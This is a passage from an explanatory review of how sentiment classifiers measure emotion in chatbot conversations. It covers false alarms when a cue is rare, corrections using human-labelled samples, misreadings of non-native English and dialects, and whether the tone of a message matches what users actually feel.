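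Suppose all users begin neutrally. At the end, 20% thank the chatbot, 20% are mildly annoyed and the rest are still neutral. If each emotional message is half a point from neutral, the average change is zero. But suppose the classifier recognises 90% of the thanks and 40% of the annoyance, and labels the rest neutral:

measured change = (0.20 × 0.90 × 0.5) − (0.20 × 0.40 × 0.5) = +0.05

A larger sample would not remove this rise. A prompted classifier might not err in this direction, however. If it labeled curt closing messages as disapproval, it could produce a false fall instead. Researchers could test this by asking people to label the openings and endings of several hundred chats and comparing the classifier's errors in each. Anthropic has published no such comparison.

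### Rare cues and false alarms

When a cue is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if the classifier is good. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is the share of cases without the cue that the classifier does not flag.

Suppose 3% of conversations contain a cue, such as a user seeking emotional support, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In 10,000 conversations, the results would be:

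| | Cue present | Cue absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 725 flags, or 33%, are correct. The classifier also makes the cue appear more than twice as common as it is, at 7.25% instead of 3%.

The proportion of correct flags falls further for rarer cues. Nguyen and colleagues' encoder classified 78% of the tweets in the irony test correctly, but the test's creators had artificially balanced it to include many ironic tweets. If the encoder did equally well on ironic and sincere chat messages, and 2% of chat messages were ironic, about one in fifteen of its flags would be correct.

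Rosenthal and colleagues note that errors in opposite directions can cancel when the aim is to estimate the share of texts with each tone rather than to label each text. If a classifier calls 100 positive tweets negative and 100 negative tweets positive, the totals are still right. This supports measuring tone across many conversations, but errors cancel least well for rare cues. The table has 485 false alarms and only 60 misses, and specificity would have to be about 99.4% for the two to cancel.

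A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75 = 0.03, which is correct.

The formula is very sensitive to errors in specificity. Assuming 94% would lower the estimate to 1.7%, and assuming 96% would raise it to 4.3%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point would require labeling about 1,800 conversations that do not contain the cue. Human checks in studies of chatbot logs are usually far smaller. Anthropic's final check, for example, covered 100 conversations. It is also unsafe to use error rates from another kind of text, because a classifier that produces few false positives on tweets may produce many on pasted emails.

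### False alarms in long conversations

Long conversations collect more false alarms when a single flagged message marks the whole conversation. For N messages, a false alarm rate of f per message and independent errors:

chance of wrongly marking the conversation = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of unemotional messages as emotional, an unemotional conversation of 50 messages has a 39% chance of being marked by mistake. Heavy users could then appear to have more emotional conversations than light users simply because their conversations are longer.

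Phang and colleagues propose an adjustment that imagines drawing a fixed number of messages, K, from every conversation. If m of the N messages are flagged, the conversation receives the probability that at least one flagged message would be in the draw:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. Conversations with fewer than K messages keep the ordinary score of 1 or 0. If K is 10, a 50-message conversation with one flag scores 0.2 instead of 1, and one with five flags scores 0.69.

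The adjustment makes long and short conversations comparable, but it doesn't remove false alarms. In the example, it reduces the average false score of a 50-message conversation from 0.39 to about 0.10, the same as for a ten-message conversation. The drawback is that if a user mentions wanting to die once in 50 messages, the conversation also scores 0.2, although that message is more important than the other 49.

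In the randomised trial, the adjustment lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to the rest, but the overall pattern across light and heavy users stayed similar. The researchers reported unadjusted scores in their main results because they are simpler to interpret. Their study of the ChatGPT platform mostly avoids the problem because the model classified each conversation in a single query instead of message by message, although a long conversation may still contain more text that the model could misclassify.

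### Correcting the results with human labels

The most dependable correction uses human labels for a random sample of the same conversations. People label the sample without seeing the classifier's answers. The researcher then works out how often they find the cue among flagged conversations and among unflagged ones, and combines the two:

true rate = (share flagged × share of flagged with the cue) + (share unflagged × share of unflagged with the cue)

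This avoids having to borrow the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from somewhere else.

How the researcher draws the sample makes a large difference. Suppose people can label 1,000 conversations in the earlier example, where 7.25% are flagged. If they take 1,000 at random and ignore the classifier, they will find about 30 with the cue and can estimate the true rate as 3%, give or take 1.1 points. If they instead take 500 at random from the flagged conversations and 500 from the unflagged ones, they might find the cue in 166 and 3 of them:

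true rate = (0.0725 × 0.332) + (0.9275 × 0.006) = 0.030

The margin of error is now about 0.7 points, the same as if people had labelled roughly 2,200 randomly chosen conversations. In this example, the classifier's labels for a million conversations save the researcher a little over half of the human labelling.

The two shares in the formula matter because the sample no longer resembles the whole. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* shows how much weighting can change a result, although its labels concern whether a chatbot completed the user's task, not tone. Two of the researchers labelled 300 WildChat conversations, split equally among those a model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed. One agreed with the model 52% of the time and the other 39%. When they weighted the three groups by how common each was in WildChat, the estimates rose to 72% and 81%.

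A harder problem is that human readers disagree, and the weighting even reversed the order of the two researchers. They agreed on only 62% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.25, mainly because they treated conversations without a real task differently. For example, a user might write "Hi" and leave after the chatbot's greeting. A correction based on one researcher's labels would have given a different answer from one based on the other's. Agreement about annoyance in the customer service chats was hardly better. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing down rules for difficult cases and having several people label each conversation.

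Privacy is the other obstacle, since someone has to read the conversations. Anthropic's labellers worked only with conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by sending feedback or reporting a bug. People who do this may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so the classifier's errors on their messages may not be typical. A company could ask a random selection of users for permission instead, though some would refuse. It would also need enough conversations from each group of users, such as native and non-native English speakers, to check each group separately, because a correction that is right on average can hide errors that differ between groups.

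## How accurately classifiers read non-native English

The few studies of second-language writers don't clearly show that classifiers mistake their plain or blunt English for negative feeling, as critics of tone analysis expect them to. One study found language models slightly more accurate for non-native writers, and in another, non-native writers scored as more positive than native speakers. But most of the writers in both studies were highly fluent, and neither study measured tone in real chatbot conversations. The clearest evidence of bias concerns a dialect of native speakers, whose English differs from a learner's.

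### How second-language writing can mislead a classifier

The messages in this table are invented.

| Feature | Message | What the user means | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller emotional vocabulary | "I feel bad about the exam" | Despair | Mildly negative |
| Idiom translated literally from French | "You take a thorn out of my foot" | Relief and thanks | Pain, or neutral |
| Different convention of directness | "Write it again. Two names are missing." | A calm request | Annoyance |
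| Spelling error | "I am so exited for tomorrow" | Excitement | Neutral |
| Switch between languages | "ok pero ya me cansé, do it again" | "ok, but I'm fed up now" | Neutral |
| Translation software | "I would appreciate a corrected version" | "Wrong again, what a joke", typed in Korean | Polite, mildly positive |

An English word list would fail on most of these examples. A current language model will probably handle the misspelling and the Spanish, and perhaps the thorn. A better model won't help much with the exam or the translated complaint, because the message doesn't show how strong the feeling is. The classifier reads the complaint's English correctly, but the wording came from the translation software.

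Classifiers can misread calm non-native speakers as annoyed. They can also misread angry ones as content, especially those who learned to complain in phrases such as "maybe it is possible to check one more time?"

### Evidence on second-language writers

For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) recruited 124 native and non-native speakers to write text for ten kinds of task. In one task, five language models predicted the rating each writer intended for a food review, and all five were more accurate for non-native writers. GPT-4o correctly predicted the ratings for 84% of their reviews and 77% of native speakers' reviews.

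GPT-4o's errors also skewed positive for native speakers but not for non-native writers. It rated about 14% of native speakers' reviews too high and 9% too low, compared with 8% each for non-native writers. As a result, native speakers would look slightly more positive than non-native writers who meant to convey the same opinion. Critics predict a gap in this direction, but this one comes from overrating native speakers, not from misreading non-native writers.

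Most of the writers rated their own English C1 or C2, the top two of the six levels on the European scale. The models are also old now, and sentiment is clearer in a food review than in most chat messages.

Kleinberg put 517 people in a happy, neutral or sad mood before they wrote about their feelings. Being a native English speaker had no detectable effect on the scores from any of six measures based on word lists. The study was designed to find small-to-moderate effects, so it could have missed a small one. Each text also had to be at least 500 characters long, which gives a writer with a limited vocabulary several chances to make a feeling clear.

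A biased classifier can look accurate if the people who supply the reference labels share its bias. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) compared learners' emails with versions that native speakers had rewritten without changing the content. About 1,500 Japanese readers each rated the writer of one email on five-point scales. They rated learners 0.49 points lower than native speakers for how approachable, trustworthy and considerate they seemed. Six language models also rated learners lower on these qualities, but by smaller amounts. These ratings don't measure how positive an email sounds, and the native speakers may have made the emails more polite as well as more fluent. Still, if readers find learners colder, they may label learners' messages as more negative, and a classifier that reproduced those labels would score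 well.

Second-language users may also have more reason to be frustrated, because they may get worse replies. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real Chinese chatbot requests into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 models and had another model rate the replies on a five-point scale. Fluency had five components, such as vocabulary and organisation, each scored from 1 to 4. A one-point improvement in a component raised the reply's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. These effects are small, but they can add up for a user who is weak in several components. If classifiers rated learners as more frustrated than native speakers, part of the difference could therefore be real.

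Zhou and colleagues did not measure tone. No published study appears to have compared a classifier's reading of the tone of learners' messages to chatbots with what the learners felt or meant to express. Even the related studies include almost no people with weak English, who are the most likely to lack words for their feelings.

Researchers could partly test how classifiers handle non-native English by writing the same complaint at four levels of fluency and checking whether the tone score changes. This would isolate the effect of wording, although if a model writes the versions, its imitation of learner English may leave out habits that real learners have.

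### The peer-feedback study

Exline, Duffin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback*, found a gap opposite to the one critics expect. They randomly sampled 500 students from an American online master's programme in computer science and studied about 41,000 comments that these students wrote or received in peer reviews of assignments between 2018 and 2022. A RoBERTa model trained on tweets labelled each sentence −1, 0 or +1, and the researchers averaged the labels for each review and then for each student.

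The 187 non-native speakers had an average score of 0.465, and the 287 native speakers averaged 0.413. This difference is equivalent to one sentence in 19 being positive instead of neutral, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for sex and age. Scores varied far more within each group than between the groups, with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

The non-native speakers may really have had a higher opinion of the work they reviewed. The course allocated reviews at random, so they didn't receive better assignments, but they may have been more enthusiastic about the exercise. When asked whether the peer-feedback system had improved their experience of the class, they answered 4.91 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for native speakers.

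Politeness norms could produce the same gap if non-native speakers held the same opinions as native speakers but expressed them more gently. Exline and colleagues cite research in which students at an American institution hedged less than students elsewhere, and other work suggesting that some non-native speakers avoid expressing disagreement. Students could also see who had reviewed them, so all reviewers had a reason to be polite.

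Classifier error is the remaining possibility. Four of the researchers labelled 400 sentences, and the classifier matched their labels only about 70% of the time. Its most common mistake was to call a negative sentence neutral, which raises the writer's score. Suppose 15% of sentences are negative in both groups, and the classifier recognises 75% of those by native speakers but only 40% of those by non-native speakers:

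false gap = 0.15 × (0.75 − 0.40) = 0.0525

That would explain the entire gap. Such a large difference in recall seems unlikely here, since over 98% of students in the surveys described themselves as native or fully fluent speakers. A smaller difference could still explain part of the gap, and the study did not report accuracy separately for the two groups.

To separate the explanations, researchers could have students privately score the work they review, and have readers label a sample of the comments without knowing who wrote them. The readers should include native and non-native speakers, in case one group judges the other's English harshly. Each explanation predicts a different pattern for non-native speakers relative to native speakers:

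| Explanation | Private scores | Readers' labels | Classifier's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference in opinion | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Politeness norms | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Classifier error | Same | Same | Higher |

If several explanations are partly right, the size of the gap in each column would show how much each explanation contributes. Politeness norms may also affect private scores, but anonymity should weaken them. If the classifier is off by one step on 30% of sentences, the readers would need to label about 1,750 sentences from each group to have a good chance of detecting an error gap of 0.052.

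### Native dialects and national varieties

Classifiers can misread even native speakers of a dialect, who have a full emotional vocabulary and a grammar with its own rules. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied African American English in tweets from Los Angeles. People labelled the emotions in 875 tweets, about half of which had many features of the dialect. For that half, the researchers used only labels from African Americans fluent in the dialect.

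SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this error less often overall, but its error rate was 2.8 times as high for tweets with many dialect features as for those with few, and it missed joy four times as often. Giving the language models labelled examples barely changed their overall accuracy.

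Profanity seems to cause much of the problem. Swearing and reclaimed slurs affected the classifiers' labels more than they affected dialect speakers' labels. Dorn and colleagues also give the example of "You're a fool", which outsiders may take as an insult but is often banter among African Americans.

The labels come from only three speakers of the dialect, and most of the dialect tweets had only two labellers. The researchers also counted any SpanEmo score of 0.05 or more as a detection, which helps explain its high false alarm rates. But the choice of labellers probably did not create the gap, because the dialect speakers generally found more anger than the other labellers did, which should have reduced false alarms.

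*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on Australian, British and Indian English. Indian English is an established national variety, but many of its speakers also use other languages. The researchers trained each model on a variety before testing it on that variety. The table shows the average F1 scores.

| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
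| Sentiment in Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

One person labelled the texts for each variety, so part of the difference could come from the labellers. Srirag and colleagues found 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts that their best model had misclassified, but only 9 in 70 misclassified Australian texts. This suggests that dialect contributed to the errors, but they did not count features in correctly classified texts, which may have had just as many.

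Neither study can replace a test on learners, because the errors may differ. A classifier that gives too much weight to swearing will be unfair to people who swear affectionately, while a learner who hedges every complaint may sound happier than they are.

### Messages that mix languages

*Code-mixing* means using two or more languages in one message or conversation. *CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) lists emotion among the reasons people do it, so a classifier that fails on mixed text may miss some of the most emotional messages.

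Training data makes a large difference to accuracy. In *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), models trained to detect sentiment on English examples scored 0.73 to 0.77 on English but 0.53 to 0.67 on mixed Hindi and English. When the same models were trained on mixed examples, they scored 0.71 to 0.73 on both.

Kodali, Shivkumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging* that a general model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worse when prompted than much smaller models trained for the task. The best versions of one smaller model, XLM-R, had F1 scores of only 0.65 to 0.78 on three collections of text that mixed Hindi and English.

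Newer models may understand mixed text better. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency* (2026) tested nine models with downloadable weights on factual questions. Their accuracy was within about 0.05 of their English accuracy on questions that mixed English with an Indian language, but up to 0.50 lower on questions entirely in an Indian language. Recalling facts differs from judging tone, but the results suggest that messages with no English may be harder for these models than mixed ones.

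### When comparing users with themselves removes the bias

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by measuring how each user's tone changes, instead of comparing one group's tone with another's. A constant error cancels out, but the method doesn't work if the classifier misses more emotion in one group. A simple model includes both kinds of error:

measured tone = offset + (detection rate × true tone)

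When the researcher subtracts the start from the end, the offset disappears but the detection rate remains:

measured change = detection rate × true change

Suppose three groups of users all start at −0.4 and end at 0, a true rise of 0.4.

| Classifier's error | Measured start | Measured end | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every message 0.1 too low | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Detects 80% of the emotion | −0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
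| Detects 50% of the emotion | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Suppose native speakers and learners both improve by 0.4 after using a chatbot, but the classifier detects 80% of the emotion in native speakers' messages and 50% in learners' messages. The measured rises will be 0.32 and 0.20, so the chatbot will seem to help native speakers more. Dividing each measured rise by the group's detection rate would recover 0.4 for both, but only if someone has separately measured each group's rate using human labels.

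Anthropic's comparison of first and last messages removes a constant error in how the classifier scores a user's English, but only if the error stays the same throughout the conversation. For example, a user might describe a problem in blunt English and then start pasting polished sentences from a translator. The classifier could record this change in wording as an improvement in mood. The comparison also doesn't correct for differences in how well the classifier detects emotion in native and non-native English.

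Changes in the mix of users can also distort comparisons between months. If a classifier scores second-language writers 0.05 too low and their share of users grows from 30% to 50%, the platform's average score falls by 0.01 even if no one's tone changes.

### What leaving out other languages does

When researchers keep only English conversations, as Phang and colleagues did, their results describe only those conversations. Suppose someone has 85 conversations in English, mostly about work, and 15 in Portuguese, mostly about home. If 2 of the English conversations and 6 of the Portuguese ones are emotional, the true share is 8%, but the share among the English conversations is only 2.4%. Requiring at least 80% of a user's conversations to be in English would not exclude this person. The English-only figure can also be too high, for example if someone confides in English because their family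 can't read it.

Language filters can also remove messages from people who are writing in English. The software Srirag and colleagues used gave Australian and British Reddit comments an average probability of 0.98 of being English, but gave Indian comments only 0.87, which they attribute to code-mixing. A strict cut-off, such as the 0.98 they applied to Google reviews, would probably exclude many Indian comments. Zhou and colleagues set out to study non-native users, but they removed every request with sentences in more than one language.

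If a platform included every language without further checks, it would no longer miss conversations, but its results would contain errors of unknown size. It could instead publish separate results for each language, along with the classifier's accuracy on a human-labelled sample. Conversations that mix languages would need their own category, because a filter that assigns each conversation to one language would hide the switches between languages.

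## Whether expressed tone matches what the user feels

### What customers reported about their own messages

After finishing their 12 chats, the volunteers in Labat and colleagues' customer service experiment went back to the first one and labelled the emotion in each of their own messages, choosing from the same list as the outside readers. The readers agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61), but the average agreement between a reader and the writer was only 0.21.

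Much of the mismatch involves gratitude. Of the messages that a reader or the writer labelled as grateful, 28% got the label from both, 56% only from the reader, and 16% only from the writer. Readers agreed almost perfectly with one another about gratitude, but when a reader saw it, the writer reported it only about one time in three.

The phrase "thank you" explains both results. It can express a feeling, but it is also the usual way to acknowledge an answer and end a conversation. Customers often thanked the operator even after being referred elsewhere for help, and Labat and colleagues suggest that these thanks may only have been a way to close the chat. A reader who sees "ok, thank you" has little reason to label it anything but gratitude, even though the writer may remember only wanting to end the chat.

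Readers mostly missed relief, fear and admiration. In more than 70% of the cases where the writer or the reader chose one of these labels, only the writer did. A customer who learns that a refund is coming may feel relieved and type "thank you", and readers often labelled such messages as gratitude. That error hardly affects a sentiment score, because relief and gratitude are both positive. But missing a customer's fear, or mistaking routine politeness for real gratitude, makes the customer seem happier than they are.

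The figure of 0.21 probably makes sentiment scores look worse than they are. Readers used the label "desire" for requests, such as wanting a refund, but most customers presumably didn't think of that as an emotion. In 91% of the cases where a reader or a customer chose the label, only the reader did. The volunteers playing the customers were also acting out problems they didn't have, had no training with the labels, and had chatted for about an hour and a half before labelling anything. Real customers might feel more of what they write, and might remember it better if asked immediately.

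### Authors, readers and language models

Social media posts show a similar mismatch. In a study by Li and colleagues, 123 Americans uploaded 729 posts they had written in the past year and selected every emotion that applied from 28 labels, including "neutral". Six other people labelled each post, three who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts. The table compares these labels with the authors' own, averaged across the 28 labels.

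| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models identified about half of the emotions that authors reported feeling, while human readers identified just over a quarter. But when a model named an emotion, it was no more likely to be right than a reader who resembled the author. Giving the models the author's age, gender and race barely helped.

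Some of the information readers would need isn't in the text. One author introduced a pet with "He's a ringneck dove" and a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Many other posts came from Reddit discussions that the readers could not see. A newer model might guess better, but it would still lack the rest of the conversation. Conversely, authors often chose "neutral" for posts with clearly emotional wording.

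Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions their post expressed, rather than what they felt. Someone who writes "so happy for you both!" under an ex's wedding photo can truthfully select joy without feeling it. The scores therefore measure how well readers identify the emotions authors believe they expressed, and readers may be worse at identifying what authors felt. The question's wording may also help explain why phrases such as "thank you" appeared in posts with near-perfect agreement, when the same phrase caused so much disagreement in the customer service chats. Another possible reason is that people have less need to thank anyone in a post than at the end of a chat.

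Having 28 labels makes the test hard, since confusing joy with excitement counts as an error. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) measured how much broader categories help, using posts from Vent, a social network whose members tag each post with their own emotion. Readers labelled 2,640 of these posts. With 88 emotions to choose from, their F1 score against the writers' tags was 0.15. When only the nine broad categories counted, such as anger, fear and affection, it rose to 0.38. Much of the disagreement was therefore about fine distinctions, but readers still often chose the wrong broad category.

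Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues also trained a classifier on millions of Vent posts, using only the writers' own tags. It still matched readers' labels better (an F1 score of 0.25) than writers' labels (0.18), probably because a classifier can learn what people usually feel when they use certain words, and readers rely on the same associations. It can't learn from the text why one particular writer felt something else. Training on self-reports is therefore not enough for a classifier to measure what writers feel.

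### When a wrong reading sounds right

For *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), researchers collected about 33,700 Reddit posts whose writers named their emotion in phrases such as "I feel scared", hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models to fill it in. GPT-4o chose the writer's exact word 31% of the time. To give credit for near-synonyms, the researchers also compared words by their links to eight basic emotions and to positive and negative sentiment. By this measure, GPT-4o matched the writer 39% of the time, or 44% when the prompt included four similar examples.

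The test is harder than ordinary tone analysis because it withholds emotion words such as "scared", which a classifier can normally use. It is more relevant to messages in which users describe a situation without naming a feeling. The models tended to choose milder words than the writers, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". A classifier with the same tendency could rate very upset users as only somewhat upset.

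Shu and colleagues then showed three emotion experts 213 posts in which the best model's word differed clearly from the writer's. The experts did not know which word was which. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. The experts often disagreed with one another, so the small difference means little, but they could not reliably pick out the writer's own word. Experts asked to check a classifier's labels might therefore approve many that the users themselves would reject.

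People and software can also disagree about the tone of the replies a user receives. In *Sentiment Matters*, 50 people typed requests to four simulated self-driving vehicles and rated how positive the replies were. A language model's scores for the replies correlated at most 0.20 with these ratings, and a word list's scores at most 0.09. Participants rated the vehicles' tone rather than their own feelings, so the study does not test whether users' words match their moods. It does suggest that people judge tone partly by the outcome of their request, so a politely worded refusal may still seem negative.

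### Three claims about tone and feeling

"Tone reflects feeling" can mean three different things:

1. The tone of a message shows what its writer feels at that moment.
2. When one person's tone changes, their mood changes in the same direction.
3. When one group of people sounds happier on average than another, it is happier on average.

A tool could be too inaccurate to tell whether a particular user is sad and still show correctly that users of one chatbot are sadder on average than users of another. It could also rank people correctly by their usual mood but miss how each person's mood changes from day to day. Each of these uses therefore needs its own evidence.

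### One person at one moment

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for individual chats. Over 14 days, 19 people had 1,093 sessions with an AI companion. In each session, they described an event in their lives and rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt on a nine-point scale before seeing the companion's estimate. The estimates, produced by Claude Opus 4.8, had a correlation of 0.67 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.32 for a word list.

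A correlation of 0.67 is high for this kind of research, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person:

remaining uncertainty = √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation, and the result is the share of the original uncertainty that remains. Suppose users' moods have a standard deviation of 2 points on the nine-point scale. A researcher who guessed the average mood for everyone would typically be wrong by about 2 points. The typical error would be about 1.5 points with the model's estimates and about 1.9 with the word list.

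A classifier working on ordinary chat logs would probably do worse than the companion, which had interviewed each user about their life and coping habits. The companion also had an example of an event the user had rated, and a memory of earlier sessions that could include its past mistakes. Its users were deliberately describing emotional events, whereas someone who types "add the Q3 numbers" reveals almost nothing about how they feel. Even with these advantages, the companion's estimates of whether users felt calm or agitated were poor, with a correlation of 0.24. A classifier with this weakness could easily confuse a panicking user with a quietly miserable one.

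Users' approval is a poor check on an AI's estimates of their emotions. Quan and colleagues found little relation between how well people felt an AI companion understood them and how accurate its numerical estimates were. People felt understood when the companion asked about their situation and acknowledged their emotions.

The link between words and mood may be much closer when people talk about something that matters to them. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on listeners' ratings of other people's speech on 273 spoken monologues, whose speakers had rated their own mood immediately afterwards. The study measured agreement with the speakers' own ratings using a coefficient similar to a correlation, which also penalises estimates that are consistently too high or too low. The models reached about 0.3 from transcripts for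 how positive or negative the speakers felt, close to human listeners' 0.35. Both models and listeners were close to zero for how calm or excited the speakers felt.

El-Tawil and colleagues had a general language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate how personally significant each monologue was to the speaker, from 1 to 5. For the most significant monologues, the same model's estimates of how positive the speaker felt had an agreement of 0.8. Agreement was 0.49 at the next level down and near zero at the lowest two. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand, and the results may not apply to chat because the monologues were spoken. If the pattern does hold in chat, Anthropic's tone scores were more informative because it studied only emotional conversations.

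On this evidence, a good model can often estimate, with a wide margin of error, whether someone describing a personal problem feels better or worse than is usual in such conversations. It can't reliably identify which emotion the person feels, and routine messages may give it almost no information about the user's mood.

### Averages across many people

Averages are more reliable, and Kleinberg's 2020 experiment shows why. He randomly assigned people to watch one of three two-minute videos: the cheerful song "Hakuna Matata" from *The Lion King*, the death of the young lion's father in the same film, or a documentary about magnets. Viewers rated their happiness from 1 to 9, averaging 6.1 after the song, 4.8 after the documentary and 2.9 after the death scene, and then wrote about how they felt.

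All six word-list measures scored the happy group's texts above the sad group's. The best measure separated the two averages by about one standard deviation. But it explained only 31% of the variation in how happy people said they were, and that figure depended partly on the videos, which had pushed people's moods apart. The published figures imply that it explained about a fifth of the variation among people who had watched the same video.

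These results are compatible because differences between individuals partly cancel out in an average. If a researcher picked one person from the happy group and one from the sad group, the happy person's text would score higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the researcher averaged the scores of 25 people from each group, the happy group's average would be higher more than 99.9% of the time.

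The averages missed a smaller difference, however. People who watched the song reported being clearly happier than people who watched the documentary, by 0.65 standard deviations, but the tone of their texts differed by 0.30 at most, and no measure convincingly separated the two groups. Average tone was better at revealing sadness than at distinguishing good moods from ordinary ones. A similar measure might not detect a chatbot lifting users from an ordinary mood to a slightly better one.

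Kleinberg also tried three kinds of classifier, each trained on two sets of film reviews. They distinguished happy writers from sad ones with only 54% to 62% accuracy, not significantly better than chance. Current language models would probably do much better, but a high score on film reviews did not guarantee that a classifier could detect a writer's mood.

Both groups in this experiment received the same instruction, so they had the same reason to use emotional words. In a chat, people have different reasons to use them at the start and at the end, because they usually open with a problem and close with thanks.

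Suppose 30% of users finish with a "thank you" that scores +0.5, while their mood and everything else they write stay neutral. When the researcher averages the last three messages, as Anthropic did, the score rises by 0.17 in each of those conversations and by 0.05 on average across all users. If only a third of the users who said thank you felt grateful, as in the customer service chats, about 0.03 of that 0.05 would come from people who didn't. Some of them might have felt relieved, but others would have felt nothing.

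The experiment therefore supports the third claim when people write in similar circumstances. This condition would usually be met when comparing the last messages of users randomly assigned to two versions of a chatbot. The experiment gives much less support to treating an average rise between first and last messages as an equal improvement in mood.

### Changes within one person

A high correlation across many chats does not prove that tone follows the ups and downs of each person. In this invented example, two users each have three chats:

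| User | Reported mood (1 to 9) | Tone (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6, 7, 8 | +0.5, +0.4, +0.3 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4 | −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 |

Across all six chats, the correlation between mood and tone is 0.83, because Ana is generally happier than Ben and writes more cheerfully. But when either of them feels better, their tone gets worse, perhaps because they joke more bluntly in a good mood. Quan and colleagues' correlation of 0.67 appears to combine differences between people with changes from one session to the next, so it doesn't measure how well the estimates followed each person. Their data include an average of 57 sessions per user, so analysing each user separately could show this.

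*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in tone and mood within the same chat sessions. Students recruited through Chinese social media spent 30 days practising mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches people to manage strong emotions. The researchers randomly assigned some to a general chatbot and others to one designed around the therapy, and 27 students in these two groups completed the study. Before and after practising, they chose one of five emojis to show their mood. Software scored the tone of their first and last messages. The table shows the average changes, with both measures on a 0–10 scale.

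| Chatbot | Change in tone | Change in reported mood |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for the therapy | +4.28 | +0.61 |
| General | +1.59 | +0.14 |

The difference in tone between the groups was statistically significant, but the difference in mood was not. The median student in each group reported no change in mood. Classifier error is unlikely to be the main reason for this mismatch, because the classifier agreed with human readers (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) about as closely as the readers agreed with each other (0.80).

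This looks very much like the result that critics predict, in which tone rises and mood hardly moves. But the two scales aren't really comparable. Ye and colleagues calculated tone from the classifier's probabilities:

tone = (5 × probability of neutral) + (10 × probability of positive)

If the classifier assigns "ok thanks" a 98% probability of being positive and a 2% probability of being neutral, the message scores 9.9, although the feeling it expresses is mild. The score partly reflects the probability the classifier assigns rather than the strength of the emotion. The emojis were 2.5 points apart, so a student who felt slightly better would probably have chosen the same one again.

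The sample is also too small to show that the two chatbots had the same effect on mood, although they ranked in the same order on both tone and mood. Ye and colleagues analysed the two measures separately, so their results don't show whether the sessions with the largest rises in tone also had the largest rises in mood, which the second claim requires.

Better data on changes over time exist for essays. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a collection in which American service workers wrote about their feelings repeatedly over several years and rated their mood each time. Researchers could use it to test whether a tone score tracks changes in each writer's mood. Success would be encouraging, but essays about feelings are much easier to interpret than requests to a chatbot.

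The second claim is plausible but mostly untested in chat. Nobody has published a large study that measures how much of a typical change in tone comes from habits such as saying thanks at the end of a conversation.

### What would settle the question for chat logs

A chatbot company could run a decisive study fairly cheaply. It would ask a random selection of users for permission to compare their conversations with short mood ratings, then collect ratings before and after, say, ten ordinary chats per person, because one chat isn't enough to distinguish a person's usual style from a change in mood. The sample should include chats about coding and homework as well as personal problems, and enough second-language users to analyse separately.

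The questions should ask about mood separately from satisfaction with the chatbot, since a message like "perfect, thanks!!" may express only satisfaction. If tone predicted satisfaction but not mood, it would still be useful to the company, but it would not be evidence of users' emotional well-being.

Users should rate their feelings at the time, before they see any label. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), participants saw an analysis of the emotions in their own messages. Four said it didn't match what they felt, and the feedback may also have changed how people wrote. Asking about mood could have a similar effect, for example by prompting someone to mention a bad day. To check for this, the company could ask only at the end of some randomly chosen chats, and compare the tone of the opening messages in those chats with the rest.

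With both measures on the same scale, researchers could then estimate how changes in tone translate into changes in mood:

change in mood = a + (b × change in tone)

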